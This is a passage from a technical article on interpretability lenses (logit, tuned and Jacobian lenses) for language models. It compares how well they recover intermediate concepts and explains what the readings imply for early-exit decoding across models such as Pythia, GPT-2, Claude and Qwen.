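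In Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers, as expected, since fewer layers separate the edit from the output. At every layer, it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This test is the more demanding of the two, and the tuned lens has a smaller advantage here than in perplexity. The test also covers only the ten directions per layer that most affect the lens's output, so it can miss information that the model uses and the lens does not.

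Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens against an experiment that does not use a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on multiple-choice exam questions, whose answers are the letters A to D, and on a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". Then they copied the hidden state from the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. This change happened at about the same depth as the first layer where the valid options filled the top ranks of the tuned lens's output. The lens can thus predict the layer at which the hidden state determines which set of answers the model will choose from, although this experiment does not test which answer the lens ranks first.

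Belrose and colleagues also tried using the tuned lens to reduce toxic outputs. Building on an earlier method, they decoded the vectors that feedforward layers add to the residual stream, ranked them by how toxic their top tokens were, and switched off the most toxic ones. In OPT-125M, the share of toxic outputs fell from 50% to 39% when they ranked the vectors with the tuned lens, and to 43% with the logit lens. The method did not significantly reduce toxicity in any of the four other models they tried.

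### Linear shortcuts between layers

In the same month, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar improvement with simpler training in *Jump to Conclusions*. They used linear regression to map the hidden state at one layer to the hidden state at any later layer. The map is a d-by-d matrix without a bias, chosen to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual later states. They fitted it on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. The tuned lens can produce any state that gives the right probabilities, whereas the regression is fitted to match the last hidden state itself, including parts that hardly affect the prediction. However, the regression needs much less computation. Each group mentioned the other's work and left a direct comparison for later.

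In the 48-layer GPT-2, the mapped states gave the same top-ranked token as the full model 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Up to layer 44, mapping raised agreement by more than 20 percentage points over using the hidden state unchanged. The gain was larger in BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. In BERT's first ten layers, the unchanged states almost never agreed with the final prediction, even when matching any of the model's top ten tokens counted as agreement. The researchers also judged by hand whether the top five tokens at each layer fitted the sentence, using 50 sentences. They found 85.4% of the tokens from mapped states plausible, against 52.8% from unchanged states. Matrices fitted on Wikipedia and applied to news, or the reverse, lost 5.5% to 8% of their precision in GPT-2 and hardly any in BERT.

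Yom Din and colleagues then used the maps for early exit, on 24-layer versions of both models. The system stopped once the gap between its two highest probabilities passed a threshold. They adjusted the threshold until the early prediction agreed with the full-depth one 95% of the time and counted the layers saved:

| Model | Unchanged hidden state | With linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 of 24 layers (5.9%) | 3.3 of 24 layers (13.8%) |
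| BERT | 3.5 of 24 layers (14.6%) | 4.8 of 24 layers (20%) |

A better exit head more than doubled the number of layers skipped in GPT-2, but only to an average of 3.3 out of 24, which would make the model at most 1.16 times as fast. That figure leaves out the computation needed for the readings. In this GPT-2 the unembedding has about 51 million weights and a layer about 12.6 million, so one reading takes about as much computation as four layers. A single check that does not lead to an exit would therefore use more computation than the exits save on average. A reading takes less computation relative to a layer in models with wider layers, such as Llama 2-13B. The experiment also tested only isolated positions in existing text, where missing keys and values and errors that carry over into later tokens do not arise.

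In the same study, some schemes that alternated between running a few layers and skipping a few with a linear map agreed with the full model more often than a direct jump to the end after running the same number of layers. From about layer 7 onwards, replacing only the attention part of the later layers with linear maps, while keeping their feedforward networks, also worked better than a direct jump. Yom Din and colleagues take this as a hint that much of the exchange of information between tokens is over by then.

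*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses fewer weights by splitting the map into two matrices with an inner width of 1% of d. For a state of 1,600 numbers, the first matrix reduces the state to 16 numbers and the second expands it back to 1,600. Together they have 51,200 weights, instead of the 2.56 million in a full matrix.

### Recurrent models and shared embeddings

The tuned lens requires layers that add to a residual stream, but it does not require attention, so it can also be applied to recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV. These models keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, whereas a transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models and one RWKV model, following the original training procedure as closely as possible.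 The tuned lens again had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

Mamba's earliest layers were an exception to the generally sensible readings. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and Paulo and colleagues found that even the tuned lens predicted that the input token would come next in these layers. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a lens could achieve a lower loss by always predicting common words, regardless of the hidden state. The tuned lens's failure to do so suggests that the translators, which started as identity maps, had not reached the best affine map after 250 training steps.

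Lopardo and colleagues found a related problem in transformers. They trained tuned lenses on their two versions of OLMo-1B. After training, the KL divergence at the input layer was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate ones, and the gap narrowed with depth. In the early layers, the shared-matrix models GPT-Neo-2.7B and Qwen3-4B also did worse than their separate-matrix counterparts, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-8B. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that a shared matrix makes early states harder to align with the output. Since all the translators trained for the same number of steps, some of the gap may instead reflect slower training from a worse starting point. Either way, an early exit head of this kind would start at a disadvantage in small models, which usually share the matrix.

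### Results from 2026

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, measured decoding accuracy in the middle layers of a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. Accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. Oskin built the model from components designed to be easy to interpret, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary models.

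Oskin also decodes each layer's updates while the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The tuned lens shows "worst" among the top words at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5, while the logit lens shows related words such as "best" and "worst" only from layer 9. Some of this six-layer lead may come from how Oskin chose the readings. The logit lens readings are always from the final position, whereas the tuned lens readings are from the position that fitted the task best for each update.

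A translator can recover only the information that an affine map can extract. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". The logit lens never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to 15. With tuned lenses, answers appeared two to five layers earlier than with the logit lens. A small nonlinear network, trained to correct the hidden state before unembedding, found many of them much earlier. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens found no right answers until layer 18. Billa concludes that the middle layers store some answers in a nonlinear form. Billa may be right, but the network was trained on the correct answers, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Belrose and colleagues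 trained their translators on the model's own output to avoid this risk.

The tuned lens can be worse than the logit lens on images. Many language models accept pictures by converting them into a series of vectors that take the place of word embeddings. *LatentLens* (2026) reports tests of tuned lenses at these image positions in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. Compared with the logit lens, interpretability rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and fell in the other three. In OLMo-7B with the CLIP encoder, it fell from 34.3% to 25.2%. Early layers improved, but layers 24 to 31 lost 31 to 44 points. A likely cause is limited training data, since the translators had seen only about 1.15 million image tokens, compared with 65.5 million tokens in the original recipe. The training objective is also a likely cause. The translators learn to match the model's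 final output, which at an image position is a prediction of what comes next and need not name anything in the picture.

Some recent comparisons have left out the tuned lens because of the same objection. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested several other ways of decoding hidden states on 18 language models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3. The goal was to recover concepts that a model uses on the way to its answer, which a lens trained to match the answer may miss. In an earlier comparison that the paper cites, the tuned lens recovered fewer such concepts than the logit lens. An early exit head, by contrast, has to produce the token that the remaining layers would have led to.

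## Do lens readings show what the model is computing?

A capable model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". If a lens shows "spider" at a middle layer, this could mean that the model would output "spider" if it stopped there. It could mean only that the hidden state contains information about spiders. Or it could mean that later layers use the concept of a spider to arrive at 8.

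A lens reading alone cannot show what later layers use. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear in later layers, and that information those layers depend on may never rank high. To find out what matters, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

One way to do this is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, as Gupta and colleagues did. In an example by Lincroft and colleagues, the model reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the logit lens after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". Copying this state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so something in the state determines the answer. But patching replaces the whole vector, so it does not show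 that the part responsible is the part the lens decoded as "France".

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens that starts from cause and effect, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If the hidden state after layer k changed slightly, how would the model's last hidden states change? A Jacobian is a matrix of such sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the j-th number of the last state per unit of change in the i-th number of the state at layer k. The change affects the last hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over all these positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix Jₖ per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

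J-lensₖ = norm(hₖJₖ) U.

If Jₖ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The tuned lens can correct the readings in both variants of the three-word model, but the J-lens corrects only one. In the variant where layer 1 reverses its two numbers, the Jacobian includes layer 2's swap back, so the J-lens corrects the reading. In the variant where layer 3 adds the same vector on every text, the Jacobian omits that vector because it does not depend on the state. The J-lens after layer 2 therefore gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, the same as the logit lens, while the tuned lens gives 0.80.

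Averaging over many texts serves a similar purpose. A model turns "spider" into "8" only when the text asks about legs, so this link should contribute little to an average over ordinary texts. A state that represents spiders makes the word "spider" more likely in many contexts, so that effect remains in the average. Training the tuned lens has the opposite effect. If an affine map can predict "8" from an early state, showing "8" lowers the loss and showing "spider" raises it.

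### Changing 8 into 6

The J-lens also gives each token a direction in the residual stream, which allows a more precise experiment than patching a whole state. The experimenter measures how much of the hidden state lies along each of the "spider" and "ant" directions, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. If these directions corresponded to the first two numbers of a three-number state, the swap would change (3.0, 0.5, 7.0) into (0.5, 3.0, 7.0).

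Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position of the spider prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let the remaining layers run. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, although the prompt mentions neither animal. They repeated the swap on 50 similar two-step factual questions, drawing replacement concepts at random from the same category. The top answer changed to the one that fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

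*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes two ways a swap can change an answer in systems whose parts exchange messages. The receiving part may combine the new message with its own knowledge, or the message may already contain the new answer. Similarly, later layers here might look up how many legs an ant has, or the "ant" direction might happen to include some of the "6" direction.

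Two results favour the lookup. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, and those swaps began to work later in the network than swaps of the intermediate concept, by a median of about 17 percent. If the "ant" direction worked by carrying a hidden "6", both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth. In another test, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia.

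This reuse was unreliable. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the matching answer came first 76 times, or 101 times when the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, and number words did worst. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept, because the lens may have the wrong direction for it.

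### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Some words that a lens reads out have no effect on the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still take the language from there. Over eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readings at the question tokens about equally often for both tasks.

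A lens can also fail to show something the model is computing. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. But the J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

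The layers at which the lens can read a word can also differ from those at which the model uses it. *MicroLens* (2026) studied the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. When the word was "undue", replacing it with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens still showed formatting symbols at that position. From layer 21 on, the word's information had already reached later tokens, so changing the word had no effect. When the word was "comfortable", the replacement failed at every layer. The lens first ranked "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23, when the answer no longer depended on it. The model had received "comfortable" as input at that position, so the early states there did contain information.

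Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a concept the lens readings capture. They estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without a lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply it, and split each direction into a part that 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Over 90 two-step questions, swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the concept's lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials. The answers to two-step questions therefore depend mostly on the part of the concept that the lens can read. The line-width experiment shows that this doesn't extend to everything a model computes.

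### How the three lenses compare

For a direct comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and typing errors. Each prompt requires a known concept that does not appear in the text and is not the predicted output. They read one position per prompt and counted the concept as found if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

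The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations and large for the other four. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, repeats this comparison on another model and also finds the J-lens ahead on all six, scoring 0.78 against 0.43 on typing errors. The tuned lens came last in the Anthropic tests and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen positions is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well will show that punctuation or line break instead.

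On one question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. It ranked some intermediate concepts, including "Mars", below its predictions of the output.

On two-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction from the hidden state changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing its logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also succeeded more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions in all three Claude models.

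The order reverses when the lenses are tested on agreement with the full-depth output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training objective would suggest, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Which lens is better depends on whether the goal is to predict the final output or to find out what the model has computed so far.

In the same comparison, the translator's matrix had almost no effect in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and removing the translator's bias made the tuned lens nearly identical to the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions there came from the bias, which is the same whatever the text. This supports the suspicion that early-layer guesses of common words, such as those Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia, come from the translator. However, a matrix trained for longer might have extracted more information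 from the same states.

### Noise, concepts, next token

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise up to about 38% of the depth. From there to about 92%, they show concepts related to the task, and the same concept often ranks first at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "orange" ranked first in a range of layers at the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", and the last layers showed "edly".

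Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early noise reflects the model or a failure of the lens, but one experiment that does not use the lens suggests that something in the model does change at that depth. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly between them. This is a real transition, but a state that has not settled on one country still contains information about both.

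Other evidence suggests that some patterns in the readings come from the lens. The Jacobian is a linear approximation of all remaining layers, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found on Qwen3-8B that its error grows with the distance to the last layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that distance alone can make readable content seem to build up. This trend appeared in Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, but each repetition also brought the model closer to the lenses' target states. A reading that becomes clearer with depth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has just computed something.

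### Failed and successful replications

In an independent test on the two smallest GPT-2 models, using 60 texts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the token's median rank was in the thousands with the J-lens and 43 or better with the logit lens. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not help.

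Most of this is compatible with the Anthropic results, since the J-lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, although its matrix includes effects on later positions. The test did not measure whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, so that remains an open question for such small models.

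Results on larger open models are better but uneven. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested J-lens directions in 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of words. This shows that the directions can push a model towards a word, but not that the model uses them on its own. In the Italian model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which each lens detected a word that the model held back. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the J-lens detected the word on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. In the first third, the counts were 14 and 12, and each lens found words that the other missed, so the difference there looks more like noise than an advantage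 for the J-lens.

A researcher whom Anthropic asked to write a public review reproduced findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 texts. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to them, but considers the lens a noisy approximation, better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the argument from depth for that model.

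The review also attributes most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B complicate this explanation. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt, compared with 17.1 for a lens that used only effects on the same position and 15.0 for one that used only effects on later positions. But the comparison didn't include a logit lens, so it doesn't establish where the lead comes from.

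Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational and their own causal. Yan and colleagues' mathematics weakens this contrast by showing that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian would equal the slope from a linear regression that predicts the average of the last states at the present and later positions. The two can differ for other distributions. For example, if a later quantity is h², and h is 0 two thirds of the time and 3 otherwise, the average slope (the mean of 2h) is 2, but the regression slope is 3. The equality also ignores the last states' dependence on positions other than the one under study. The J-lens may therefore resemble a regression more than its definition suggests, and the main evidence that it finds what the model uses comes from the swaps.

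Finally, the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. For a question whose hidden step is "photosynthesis", it could show at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built directions for whole words by averaging the hidden states that precede them. Using these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this method sometimes showed the final answer instead of the hidden step, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives whole-word directions from J-lens readings instead, and its swaps produced the intended answer in 28% to 61% of trials across five models.

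### What a system would output if it stopped there

In these experiments, a layer's top reading was sometimes an intermediate result rather than a draft of the next token. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the J-lens readings, 21 reached the top at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at roughly 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. A system that output the top reading at 75% would have answered 21, the sum in parentheses, instead of 49.

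Nobody needs to use the J-lens as an exit head, but the raw unembedding can produce the same kind of error. The explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B on "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers show possible continuations such as "been" and "a", which do look like drafts. After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear among the top candidates, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

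*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-2-13B as it converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the upper half of the network, the lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari characters appeared. Such Latin forms also appeared in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B for conversions into Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek. A model that exited at one of those layers could produce the right sounds in Latin letters instead of the target script.

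The tuned lens is less likely to output "21" or "spider" because it tends to skip ahead to the answer, but that answer can be a guess rather than something the model has already computed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens infers from early states what kind of token the answer will be and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If it outputs "red" before the model has identified Mars as the subject of the question, exiting at that layer gives the right answer for Mars but could also give "red" for Neptune.

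## How early do a model's predictions settle?

Early exit can save layers only on tokens whose prediction settles before the last layer. Belrose and colleagues measure when it settles with prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. In the three-word model, the readings after the three layers were "the", "Paris" and "Paris", so the prediction depth is 2 and a system could have skipped layer 3.

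Prediction depth depends on the lens as well as the model. In the variant where layer 1 stores its two numbers in reverse order and layer 2 swaps them back, the logit lens shows "Paris" after layer 1 as well. The prediction depth therefore drops to 1, although the model's output and its path to it are otherwise unchanged. A matrix that undoes the swap restores the depth to 2, and a translator that also adds the average of the later updates can bring it back down to 1. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens keeps showing "Supporters" up to layer 20, so any other prediction in that phrase must have a depth of at least 21. In the "plasma" example, the word became GPT-2's top prediction only in the last few layers, though the model must have stored it earlier.

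Prediction depth also doesn't count an early guess that matched the final one if the guess changed in between. If the readings were "Paris", "the", "Paris" and "Paris", the depth would be 3, but exiting after layer 1 would have produced the same token as the full model.

### Questions that a model learns late

If prediction depth reflects difficulty, questions that need many layers should also take a model longest to learn. Earlier work on image classifiers had found such a link. Belrose and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 12B, which has 143 public checkpoints, copies of the model saved at even intervals during training. They ran every checkpoint on multiple-choice tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the training step after which the model's answer to each question stayed the same. They then measured each question's prediction depth in the finished model.

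With the tuned lens, the two measures were positively correlated on all 11 reported tasks. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.16 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on 8 of the 11 tasks, the exceptions being MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. On two tasks, the correlation was positive with the tuned lens but negative with the logit lens. It was 0.59 and −0.34 respectively on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and 0.41 and −0.10 on QNLI.

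A prediction can settle early and still be wrong. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options each, Pythia 12B was right 21.4% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the correlation between how early answers settled in training and how early they settled across layers was still 0.50. Some answers may therefore settle early because the model has a bias, such as a preference for one option, rather than because it has solved an easy question.

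### A final guess looks like any other

A prediction depth of 20 in a 32-layer model means that the readings after layers 20 to 32 all ranked the same token first. Nobody can know this until layer 32 has run, so prediction depth shows which layers a system could have skipped if it had known the later readings in advance.

Later layers can greatly change a model's early predictions. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that when the top token at layer 1 was one of the ten most common tokens, the last layer had a different top token almost 80% of the time. When the top token at layer 1 was outside the 1,000 most common, it changed nearly every time. Predictions decoded from deeper layers changed less often.

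A prediction that has stayed the same for many layers isn't necessarily final either. On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" up to the last layers, regardless of the text. A system that stops once the prediction is stable could therefore output this default instead of an answer based on the text.

### Some tokens settle much earlier than others

Gupta and colleagues grouped four models' predicted tokens by part of speech, using 100,000 text fragments for each model and category, and recorded the layer at which each token first ranked highest under the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at about layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction when that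 prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

Common words rank first in early layers at almost every position, so "the" may reach the top at layer 5 even if the model has not yet computed that "the" comes next. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which each token rose to the top for the last time, and function words still came before content words. They also trained a lens in which the most common token contributed a thousandth of its usual share of the updates. That token still dominated the early readings, which makes it less likely that its prominence comes only from its frequency in the translator's training data.

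A token's position within an answer also affects how early its prediction settles. On factual questions that Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, one-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" takes little further computation to predict. Early exit would therefore save the most computation on words that the preceding text almost determines.

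A similar split appears in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the raw unembedding to the layers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled at fairly early layers, while predictions of the numbers after "+" and "=" settled late. Across eight model settings and four science and mathematics benchmarks, responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69. That figure comes from grouping responses into five bins and correlating the bins' averages, which smooths out much of the variation between individual responses.

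Their test for a settled token compares whole distributions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, never exceeds 1. A token counts as settled at the first layer where the divergence from the final distribution is at most 0.5. This is a loose standard. If the last layer gives "fish" 0.88 and "help" 0.12, and an earlier layer has them the other way round, the divergence is 0.47, so the token counts as settled at a layer that would output the wrong word. The measure may be good enough for comparing responses, but it cannot say where a system could safely stop.

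### What the upper layers do

Layers still change the hidden state after a prediction has settled. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied these changes mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school math problems. They measured the size of each layer's update relative to that of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

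Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it. If 64 updates of size 1 are all at right angles to each other, their sum has size 8, and the next update of size 1 is only an eighth as large as that sum. But Csordás and colleagues also found that the upper layers work differently. When they left out one layer at a time at earlier positions in a text, leaving out a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. For the token being predicted, however, the second half mattered about as much as the first.

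Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half of the network mainly refines the probabilities of the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse. Logit lens readings are consistent with this: from about the middle layer on, their divergence from the final output falls and their top five tokens increasingly match the final five. Later tokens therefore seem to depend little on the layers that an early exit would skip, but the token being predicted does depend on them. The experiment also skipped only one layer at a time, while an exit at layer 40 of 80 skips 40.

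Estimates of how much of a model's depth is used depend on the measure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies three measures to the Qwen2.5 models. The first is the layer where updates stop cancelling what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. The second is the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens passes 0.3. On grade-school problems, the effective depth of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B was 73%, 91% and 94% of its layers, respectively. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the KL measure gave 7% on these problems but 75% and 89% on two other datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens-based measures are unstable.

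*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by removing layers. The shallow layers mattered most when the test measured retrieval or the probability of given text. Reasoning and generation depended on middle and deep layers as well. A test based on likelihood can therefore make a layer look unnecessary even when the model needs it to write a correct solution.

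### Do harder problems take more layers?

Early exit would be most useful if models solved easy problems in few layers and used the rest only for hard ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation, and this average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent increase from everyday language questions to school mathematics and then to olympiad-style problems.

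Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models had to name the relation between two people, in one word, from a chain of two to ten family relations, with longer chains being harder. In a two-step example, the model reads that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and must say what Elizabeth is to Michael. Family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length, but in several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains.

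The two other studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, whereas Curth and colleagues looked only at the token that contains the solution. Most tokens in a worked solution are connecting words and copied numbers, which may be equally easy to predict in easy and hard problems, so an average could hide the difference. Even so, the effect was limited to some models and to layers well above the middle of the network.

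Curth and colleagues also found that in almost all models, probability concentrated on family words and then spread out again in the last layers. The top-ranked token can stay the same while this happens, so a probability-based measure may show a prediction still changing when greedy decoding would already output the right word.

### Making models use more of their depth

Some researchers regard layers that do little as waste and try to put them to work. In September 2026, Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, an essay from Q Labs, proposed a measure of how many layers influence a prediction. Let p be the final distribution, q_ℓ the logit lens reading after layer ℓ, and ℓ* the layer at which the KL divergence between them is largest. Then

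d_lens = the first layer ℓ after ℓ* at which D(p‖q_ℓ) ≤ ε.

Starting after the peak excludes early layers whose reading happens to be close to the final one before the divergence reaches its maximum. In the companion paper, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) set the threshold ε at 2 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), or about 2.9 bits. This threshold is generous, because if the last layer gives a token a probability of 100%, an earlier layer can pass by giving that token only 14%, even if it ranks another token first.

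The essay compares models each trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A deep standard transformer had a d_lens of 20 layers. A second model ran the same number of layers but, at some points, rescaled the residual stream and added back the output of an early block. Its d_lens was 24. A third model included this change and also gained layers partway through training, and its d_lens was 36. The essay reports that a model with both changes matches the loss of a standard transformer while using 1.6 times less computation, and projects a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶ operations.

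Chen, Vegesna and colleagues call the measure a proxy, since later layers can keep changing a prediction that is within the threshold, and the measure doesn't detect idle layers in the middle. Rescaling the stream may also change how well the raw unembedding can read the middle layers, so part of the rise from 20 to 24 could come from the lens. But if the gains hold at larger scale, developers will have a reason to adopt designs in which predictions settle later, and early exit would be able to skip fewer layers in those models.

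### The oracle test of March 2026

Many reports of large savings from early exit are based on models from 2023 or earlier. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether early exit could still save as much in newer models. They tested Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two generations of Mamba, and scored several others. They took 100 prompts from each of four datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming). They used greedy decoding and limited output to 1,024 tokens.

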